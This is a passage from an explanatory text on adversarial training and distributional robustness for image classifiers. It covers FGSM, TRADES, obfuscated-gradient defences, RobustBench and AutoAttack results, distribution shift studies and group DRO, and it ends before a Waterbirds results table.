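The first practical version of adversarial training needed less computation. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the full ε in a single step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which they called the fast gradient sign method. They trained a network for handwritten digits on an equal mix of clean images and images altered this way. Its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

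The single step finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget, which it may be when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large ε overfitted to the one-step examples and had no robustness against PGD. A network can lower its training loss without removing its weaknesses by bending the loss around each training image so that the first gradient points in a harmless direction. An attacker who takes several small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, can still find the harmful directions.

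### Balancing clean and altered images

Mądry and colleagues' objective contains only altered images. TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, keeps the clean image and adds a term for stability:

E_P[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. Minimising the first term lowers the loss on the clean image. The second term penalises any change in the network's answer when the image is altered within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right.

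Suppose a network gives a clean cat photograph 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and gives the worst altered version 60% and 40%. The loss on the clean image is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226. The total loss adds β times the divergence to the clean loss. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, about a third of it from the clean image. With β = 5 it is 1.24, nearly all of it from the divergence, so training will mostly reduce the divergence. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used β = 5.

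The two terms correspond to two kinds of failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the model got 60 wrong without an attack and another 440 only under attack. Raising β puts more weight on reducing the 440, but may increase the 60 slightly.

### Defences that only looked strong

Many other defences seemed to match or beat adversarial training until someone attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients: the network was as easy to fool as before, but the attacker could no longer use its gradients to find out how. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the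 budgets that the defenders had set. Used on their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value in a photograph to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying it. A minute change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 can still push a pixel to the next multiple, and some combinations of such changes still make the network misclassify the photograph. Athalye and colleagues attacked defences of this kind by keeping the rounding when computing the network's output and leaving it out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough, since the rounded picture is close to the original. Against defences that alter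 the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

They also listed checks for whether a test is too weak. A one-step attack should not beat one with many steps, and an attacker who can't see the model should not beat one who can. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. An attack that can change the input by any amount should always succeed. Mądry and colleagues describe an earlier paper whose result fails the last check. The paper reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any limit above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier could reach that accuracy.

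### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who design the tests for their own defenses have an incentive to make them weak, even if they don't mean to. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same attack, AutoAttack, at the same budget. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can work where gradients are misleading. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail.

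Even so, the result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The exact figure is NP-hard to compute even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Certified methods give a lower limit, but it is often very low. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, because AutoAttack is known to be unreliable on them. It also flags doubtful results and publishes a lower figure when an attack designed for a particular model reduces its accuracy further.

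The leaderboard still lists three failed defences from 2019 and 2020, which have clean accuracy between 89% and 94% but robust accuracy below 0.3%. AutoAttack remains in general use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table tracks some of the leading methods on RobustBench at the usual attack limit of 8 brightness steps (8/255). Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy measured under any recorded attack.

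| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Multi-step adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Extra unlabelled images (2019) | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Larger network, extra images (2020) | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |

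One-step training has become usable too: a method from 2020 scores 43.21%, almost as much as the multi-step original.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the model in the last row, which seems to hold the record for robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the record to MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse takes Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network and suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average. The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack alone. When an attacker handles the new component with the substitute gradients that Athalye and colleagues invented, robust accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 classes, RobustBench reports a similar fall for MeanSparse, from 44.78% to 42.25%, which is below the leader's 42.66%. Eight years after the ICLR defences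 failed, a standard test can still overrate a new component if it doesn't attack that component directly.

No later model seems to have outperformed these. Bunzel notes that the newest entry on RobustBench is from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on CIFAR-10.

### Can scale close the gap?

Robust accuracy of about 74% on tiny photographs in ten classes is not impressive when clean accuracy is close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the adversarial loss with a formula. For synthetic images of perfect quality it reads

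L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Poorer images raise both E and the term for data.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more images with the same amount of computation beat it by about one percentage point.

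The formula predicts that robust accuracy will eventually level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The exact numbers are unreliable because they extrapolate to hundreds of millions of times the computation behind the researchers' best model. But even if the estimated computation were a thousand times too high, that accuracy would still be out of practical reach for this method.

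Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining errors came from the attacked images themselves. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these images. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that too few raters could still recognize the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the object look like a different animal or vehicle.

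Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the study is small and its three human raters were not independent of the research. The raters also misclassified some of the unaltered originals, so the attack can't explain all of the errors that make up the remaining 10% or so. However, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further.

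Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid images explain why neither reaches 100% but not why the network does so much worse than people.

### The price in computation and specialisation

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that training with ten attack steps makes each iteration take nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also needs larger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but their best model processed 500 million images during training, most of them synthetic.

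The protection is also specific to the changes used in training. Mądry and colleagues' network for digits, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when the attacker's budget was slightly larger. The type of limit matters too. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel, while an ℓ₂ budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. A defender therefore has to guess what changes an attacker will make. Whether the protection extends to changes that no attacker chose is a separate question.

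### The price in clean accuracy

Most papers compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, which makes it hard to see what users give up by choosing a robust model if no one attacks it. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between robust and ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

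| Test and budget | Robust models | Gap, all matches | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

About half the matches, 94 of 184, are approximate, because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact architecture. The largest gap, on CIFAR-100, depends on them most and shrinks by 3.5 points without them. (Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average is 87.5%.)

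These averages include methods that are years out of date, so they overstate how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing a current one. The best model's loss depends heavily on which ordinary network it is compared with. Bartoldson and colleagues' model has 93.68% accuracy on clean images, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on RobustBench, but that network is smaller and had no synthetic images to learn from. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data has 99.5% accuracy, which is 5.8 points higher, and the robust model makes more than 12 times as many errors on clean images as that classifier. A developer who faces attackers might consider this a small loss, but it would be foolish to accept it without that threat.

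### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about why clean accuracy falls. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent and not a result of poor training. He also cites Pang and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that the two can be reconciled with a proper definition of robustness.

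Extending the linear classifier from the start of this section shows when clean and robust accuracy really do conflict. Suppose the 100 weak features all equal +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and add one strong feature that is +1 for 90% of cats and −1 for 90% of dogs. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can give a cat exactly the weak features of a dog. A classifier that relies on the weak features therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that relies on the strong feature has 90% of each. No classifier can have 100% clean accuracy and any robust accuracy, however much data it is trained on, because an altered cat with a strong feature of +1 is almost identical to an unaltered dog that unusually has +1 too.

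With a budget of 0.15, the conflict disappears. The attacker can lower a cat's weak features only to −0.05, a value no unaltered dog has. A classifier can use the weak features when their average is above 0.05 or below −0.05, and the strong feature otherwise. This classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy, the highest possible under this attack.

The human study suggests that the perturbation budget is large enough to turn one class into another for roughly 7% of CIFAR-10 test photographs. In such cases training may reward the wrong answer, and Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images too. For the other 93%, the object apparently remained recognisable, which suggests that limited data and methods are the larger cause. Clean accuracy rose from 87% to almost 94% as networks and datasets grew, which fits that explanation,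 though ordinary networks also improve with more data.

MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on RobustBench, runs an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one together and mixes their outputs. It has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. An adversarially trained network the same size as the one in MixedNUTS, trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy by itself. Adding the ordinary network therefore raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers robust accuracy by about one, but it requires running both networks.

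## Does adversarial training help when the data themselves change?

An adversarially trained network may have to work on images unlike those it learned from, such as scans from a new hospital. Its robust accuracy on the new images matters if someone attacks it there; otherwise, only its ordinary (clean) accuracy matters.

A training method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two networks of the same design on changed versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The adversarially trained network classified 64.6% of them correctly, and 30.2% under attack. The other, trained with PLAT, a method that copes well with ordinary damage to images, classified 80.3% correctly, but none under attack.

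### Protection against attacks after a shift

Li and colleagues tested 706 robust models, 187 of them already published, in three settings: CIFAR-10 with the usual pixel budget (ℓ∞, 8/255), CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, and ImageNet with a pixel budget of 4/255. They used 23 dataset shifts, made up of the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C and four alternative image collections for each of the two datasets. They tested the models on the shifted images with the kind of attack the models had trained against, and on the original images with six attacks they had not trained against. Two of these six used a larger budget or a different norm, and the others included recolouring the image and warping it slightly.

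| Setting | Average drop in robust accuracy, changed images (points) | Average drop, unfamiliar attacks (points) | Predicted ceiling, changed images (%) | Predicted ceiling, unfamiliar attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 66 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 | 42 | 71 | 35 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 43 | 52 |

Some shifts did much more harm than average. In the first setting, robust accuracy fell by 38 points on artistic renditions of the objects, 32 under altered contrast and 30 in fog.

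The ceilings come from a linear trend like the one Miller and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy. For most shifts, a model's robust accuracy on the original images closely predicts its robust accuracy on the changed ones (R² above 0.9). The ceiling can be estimated from two models. Robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4% for the CIFAR-10 network trained on 50 million synthetic images, and from 43.3% to 25.3% for a model trained with a fast one-step method. A line through these two points has a slope of (44.4 − 25.3) / (70.7 − 43.3) ≈ 0.70, so each extra point on the original images adds about 0.7 points on the changed ones. A model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images would reach 44.4 + 0.70 × (100 − 70.7) ≈ 65% on the changed ones. Li and colleagues got 66% by fitting a line to all their models in this setting.

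They take this as evidence of diminishing returns, because the more robust models lose more points under shift. In this pair, the stronger model loses more points (26 against 18) but keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy (63% against 58%), so it would still be the better choice. The ceilings are rough because they depend on the line continuing far beyond the best existing models, and for some shifts, including fog and contrast, the fit gets worse when only the stronger models are counted. They are forecasts for current methods, and a new method might do better.

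A few methods beat the trend, but mostly on unfamiliar attacks, where hypersphere embedding, MMA and adaptive smoothing scored 16.2, 10.7 and 9.4 points above the line. Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on every model, so an attack designed for one of these methods might lower its score, as happened to MeanSparse. On changed images, hypersphere embedding had 32.4% robust accuracy, almost exactly what the two-model line predicts. The method VR beat the trend on changed images by 1.7 points, but its ordinary accuracy on them was 8 points lower than with standard adversarial training.

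Models can also fall far below the line. One published method, HAT, lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. HAT ranked 22nd on the original images but 57th when the ranking included shifts and unfamiliar attacks, so a buyer who checked only the first ranking would have missed the problem.

### Training on several domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that robustness carries over to new data. They trained each network on several domains and tested it on one not used in training. With the PACS dataset, for example, a network might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then tested on sketches. The table gives their results in per cent. The attack was AutoAttack, with a pixel budget of 2/255.

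| Dataset | Ordinary training: accuracy, new domain | Adversarial training: accuracy, new domain | Adversarial training: robust accuracy, familiar domains | Adversarial training: robust accuracy, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife) | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
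| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 93.6 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

In Alhamoud and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy fell by 12 to 22 points on four of the five datasets, about as much as in OODRobustBench. Their conclusion sounds like the opposite of Li and colleagues' because the two teams use different baselines. Li and colleagues compare a robust model's accuracy before and after the shift, and find a large loss. Alhamoud and colleagues compare the robust model with an ordinarily trained one, whose robust accuracy is close to zero everywhere, so 57% is a great improvement. Their task was also easier in some ways, since the networks had seen several domains in training and the attacker had a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

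In both studies, the model that was more robust on familiar data was usually more robust on new data too. Alhamoud and colleagues trained a second set of networks with TRADES, and these had higher robust accuracy than the first set on every dataset, in both the familiar domains and the new one.

The wildlife photographs are an exception. Ordinary accuracy fell from 71.6% in familiar domains to 27.5% in the new one, which explains part of the fall in robust accuracy, since robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy. But the model also became more vulnerable to attack on the images it classified correctly. About 74% of these were still classified correctly under attack in familiar domains, compared with only 14% in the new domain. On PACS, that share fell from 82% to 75%.

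It may be hard to know in advance which case applies. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested a certified method, which guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. A standard score of how similar the domains' images look did not predict how much of the guarantee would carry over to a new domain. Photographs scored as the least similar to the other PACS domains, yet the guarantees against shifting or rescaling the picture carried over best to them.

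### Accuracy when nobody attacks

The same table shows that adversarial training did not raise ordinary accuracy in the new domain on any of these five datasets. The difference on the tissue slides is small enough to be due to chance, because results there varied by about two points from run to run. On the wildlife photographs, accuracy was almost 17 points lower with adversarial training.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a broader comparison, ARES-Bench, of 55 ImageNet models, including ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the ordinary version, then that of the adversarially trained version, in per cent. The ImageNet-C figures are instead 100 minus the corruption error relative to AlexNet, so higher is better throughout.

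| Test images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9 → 66.1 | 84.3 → 78.1 | 75.8 → 73.4 |
| ObjectNet: household objects, new backgrounds and angles | 17.9 → 9.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 13.2 → 12.7 |
| ImageNet-V: unusual viewpoints | 12.5 → 7.5 | 22.0 → 12.8 | 13.3 → 9.4 |
| ImageNet-C: corruptions | 23.3 → 15.3 | 55.4 → 40.7 | 34.3 → 36.6 |
| ImageNet-R: art, cartoons and other renditions | 35.4 → 40.3 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
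| Stylized-ImageNet: photographs with altered texture | 7.4 → 13.2 | 23.9 → 25.2 | 10.9 → 22.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 → 21.8 | 40.1 → 45.1 | 23.7 → 35.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks comes at the expense of robustness to natural change, which is right for most of their tests, but the effect depends on the type of change. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet and on unusual viewpoints for all nine architectures tested (convolutional networks and ViT transformers), but raised it on Stylized-ImageNet for all nine and on renditions for eight.

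The gains on renditions are impressive because the same networks got worse on the original photographs. The networks pass both of Taori and colleagues' tests, since their accuracy on renditions is higher than before and higher than their accuracy on the original photographs would predict. They probably improve because adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on fine texture, and a cartoon cat has a cat's shape but not the texture of its fur. The size of the ViT-B gain is less certain because Liu and colleagues trained the robust version themselves but took most of the ordinary models from elsewhere, so the two may differ in more than adversarial training.

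### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019 for why the kind of shift matters. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming the fine detail. Noise adds high frequencies and blur removes them, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones. A network that has learned to ignore small pixel changes depends less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so noise and blur should reduce its accuracy less, while fog and contrast changes should reduce it more. Yin and colleagues reported this pattern for adversarial training, which improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it under fog and contrast changes.

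An average over all corruptions mixes the gains with the losses, which may be why the mechanism is hard to see in the ImageNet-C scores above. OODRobustBench gives some indirect support for Yin and colleagues' claim. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of only 9 points with Gaussian noise but 30 in fog. The support is indirect because these figures are for images under attack, while the claim is about ordinary accuracy.

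In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary one on the 50,000 unaltered photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Only the robust network was right on 4.3% of the images, and only the ordinary network was right on 10%. When they filtered out the high frequencies, the ordinary network correctly classified 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had got right before, so fine detail does seem to have misled it on some images.

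This evidence is weaker than it looks. The ordinary network had misclassified all these images, so any change to them could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges also removed about a third of the images from the group, but others replaced them, so the group stayed about the same size. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the high frequencies of a misclassified image onto another photograph, that photograph received the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. High frequencies matter, but apparently only in combination with the rest of the image.

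If the aim is accuracy rather than protection against attacks, adversarial training can keep some of its benefit without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature by its average and spread over a batch of images. Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 4 on altered ones. A mixed batch has an average of 3, which is wrong for both. AdvProp, a method from 2019, keeps separate averages for clean and altered images during training and uses the clean ones afterwards. Its developers reported higher accuracy on both ordinary and shifted ImageNet photographs. PLAT, from Kireev and colleagues' 2022 study of adversarial training against common corruptions, has a similar aim. It reached 80.3% accuracy on changed images but lacked robust accuracy, so a user may give up protection against attacks.

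### When adversarial training favours spurious features

It would be natural to expect adversarial training to discourage spurious features, since an attacker can exploit them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that it can do the opposite. They study a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ. If the attacker has budget ε, the worst-case squared error on an example is

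( |Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖_q )²

where ‖θ‖_q depends on the type of budget. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the cat-and-dog classifier, and for an ℓ₂ budget it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose the label Y equals a core feature, and a background feature equals the core feature throughout the training data. Model A gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 0. Model B gives each a weight of 0.5, so it makes the same predictions on the training data. An ℓ₂ attack of size ε can change A's output by ε but B's by only ε√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favors B, which will fail when the background feature no longer matches the core feature.

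With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move both outputs by ε, so adversarial training does not favor B. But if the background feature is always three times as large as the core feature, a model can use the background alone with a weight of 1/3. The attacker can then move the output by only ε/3, so adversarial training favors the spurious feature.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten with ℓ₂ budgets and ten with ℓ∞ budgets. In one test, they measured the gap in accuracy between objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The gap was larger than for ordinary networks in nine ℓ₂ models and five ℓ∞ models. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, the gap was larger in all ten ℓ₂ models and six ℓ∞ models. The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ₂ training and mixed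 for ℓ∞ training, much as the theory predicts.

They also found that adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain, which did not happen on ImageNet-C. They attribute this extra loss to backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the angle of the objects, so the cause is less clear than in the pasted pictures. The loss may also depend on the architecture. In ARES-Bench, adversarial training reduces ResNet-50's ObjectNet accuracy from 24% to 14% of its ImageNet accuracy, whereas ViT-B's stays at 17%.

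Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when the effect reverses. Their main model has two classes and two features. The core feature always agrees with the class, and the spurious one agrees in a certain share of the training examples. Each feature's values form two clusters, which can be close together or far apart. They fit a linear classifier, then moved every training example by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the classifier do worse. They fit a second classifier to the altered examples and tested both on data in which the spurious feature is useless.

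A simplified example shows why adversarial training can help or hurt when the data change. Suppose the core feature is around +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the spurious feature is around +2 or −2.

- If the spurious feature agrees with the class 95% of the time, its average in the positive class is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 lowers this to 1.3, a loss of 28%, and lowers the core feature from 1 to 0.5, a loss of half. The core feature has suffered more, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious one.
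- If it agrees only 70% of the time, its average is 0.8. The same attack lowers this to 0.3, a loss of 63%, so the second classifier relies more on the core feature.

The effect also reverses at 95% agreement if the core feature's clusters are at ±2 and the spurious feature's are at ±1. The core feature then loses 25% and the spurious feature loses 56%.

Wang and colleagues' full analysis is consistent with this. ℓ∞ changes reduced reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. They were harmful when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate. ℓ₂ changes gave no consistent benefit. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the attack at every step, produced the same pattern. But all the tests used synthetic data built to match the theory, because separability is hard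 to measure in real images. Developers can't yet use this result to predict the effect on a given dataset.

### Which shifts it suits

Adversarial training's best-supported gains in ordinary accuracy are on changes of texture and style, such as cartoons and paintings, with some evidence of gains on noise and blur. Accuracy tends to fall when backgrounds or viewpoints change, and probably in fog or under altered contrast. Even where adversarial training helps, methods that need less computation may do better. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions by 5 points, while Hendrycks and colleagues gained almost 11 by training on distorted copies of images. In ARES-Bench, a ViT-B pretrained on a larger dataset outscored the adversarially trained one on all ten test sets. If someone may attack the model, neither alternative can replace adversarial training, which is then worth having after most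 shifts despite the losses in ordinary accuracy.

All these studies are of image classification, so they don't show what would happen with a model like Epic's, which uses medical records. Li and colleagues excluded inputs from classes absent in training. The medical evidence comes from one dataset of tissue slides, and Miller and colleagues found that accuracy at a new hospital in that dataset is hard to predict even for ordinary networks.

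## Can a model be protected against a whole set of distributions?

Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to individual inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same worst-case approach to whole distributions. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might face in use, and training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest expected loss on the worst of them:

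min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Usually 𝒬 contains every distribution within some distance ρ of the training distribution P. If the data in use come from a distribution Q in this set, the model's expected loss on them can't exceed the maximum in the formula. The developer therefore only needs to know a set that contains Q.

### Reweighting examples or moving them

The choice of distance determines which shifts the set contains. Some distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare how common each input is under the two distributions, so they allow Q to reweight the training examples. Suppose eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have a loss of 2.0, so the average is 0.48. If Q may make any example up to twice as common, the worst Q puts 40% of the weight on the two hard examples, and the expected loss rises to 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86.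 Training against this set gives hard examples more weight, but reweighting can't add new kinds of input, such as cartoons to a collection of photographs.

The Wasserstein distance does allow new inputs. It is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving examples:

W(P, Q) = min over M of E_M[ c(z, z′) ]

Here M is a plan for moving each example z to a new position z′, and c is the cost of the move, such as the distance between the two images. If changing a label has infinite cost, only the inputs can move.

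A limit on the average movement gives an attacker more freedom than the same limit on every example. Suppose four photographs lie at distances of 0.5, 3, 6 and 9 from the boundary where the model's answer changes. An attacker who can move each photograph by up to 1 can change only the first answer. If the limit is instead an average of 1, the total movement can be as much as 4, so the attacker can change two answers by moving the first photograph 0.5 and the second 3.

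Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the limit applies to each example separately. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) makes the connection using Wasserstein distances of order p, which are calculated by raising each movement to the power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. If three images don't move and a fourth moves by 4, the distance is 1 for p = 1 and 2 for p = 2, and it approaches 4 as p grows. At p = ∞ the distance is the largest movement, so a limit of ε means that no example may move further than ε. The worst-case loss is then the one in Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective.

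### A price on movement

The general Wasserstein problem is too hard to solve for a deep network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, relaxed it by dropping the fixed limit ρ and charging the attacker a price γ for movement. The loss on a training example z₀ becomes

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) ]

The search for z works much like PGD, with the price in place of the projection.

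If the penalty for changing the input is large enough, the search for the worst change has only one peak to find. Suppose that moving an image by δ raises the loss by δ + δ² and incurs a penalty of γδ², so the attacker maximises δ + δ² − γδ². The best move is 0.5 when γ = 2 and 0.1 when γ = 6. When γ is 1 or less, there is no best move, because the expression keeps growing with δ. In a real network, a low penalty leaves many separate peaks, and the search may miss the highest. The theory therefore requires a loss that changes smoothly with the input, and it covers only small or moderate amounts of robustness. Many networks use the ReLU, a function with a sharp corner that makes the exact search NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function.

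In return they get a certificate. With high probability, for every distance ρ at once,

max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ] ≤ γρ + (average of φ over the training data) + error term

The error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. If γ = 2 and the average of φ is 0.2, the bound without the error term is 0.3 for ρ = 0.05 and 0.4 for ρ = 0.1.

The certificate bounds the expected loss, which only loosely limits the error rate. With the usual logarithmic loss, each mistake has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an expected loss of 0.3 guarantees only that the error rate is below about 43%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the error term may make the bound too large for security-critical use, and they left that term out of their plots. On handwritten digits, their method did at least as well as other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible changes,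 but worse against large ones.

### Group DRO on the Waterbirds data

A developer who knows which spurious features are likely to cause trouble can use a much smaller set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into known groups and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so group DRO minimises

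max over groups g of E_{P_g}[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

To test this, they built the Waterbirds dataset, which Moayeri and colleagues later used. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind are on their usual background. The four resulting groups are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

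1. Give each of the four groups a weight of 1/4.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an image from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale the four weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the network on this image, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the loss is 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups. If the losses stayed the same, the weight of the waterbirds on land would rise from 25% to 69% after ten draws from each group. In practice, the network's loss on these images falls as it trains, and the weights even out. The group labels are needed only during training, and the finished network takes only the image as input.

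The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The averages use the training data's mix of groups.

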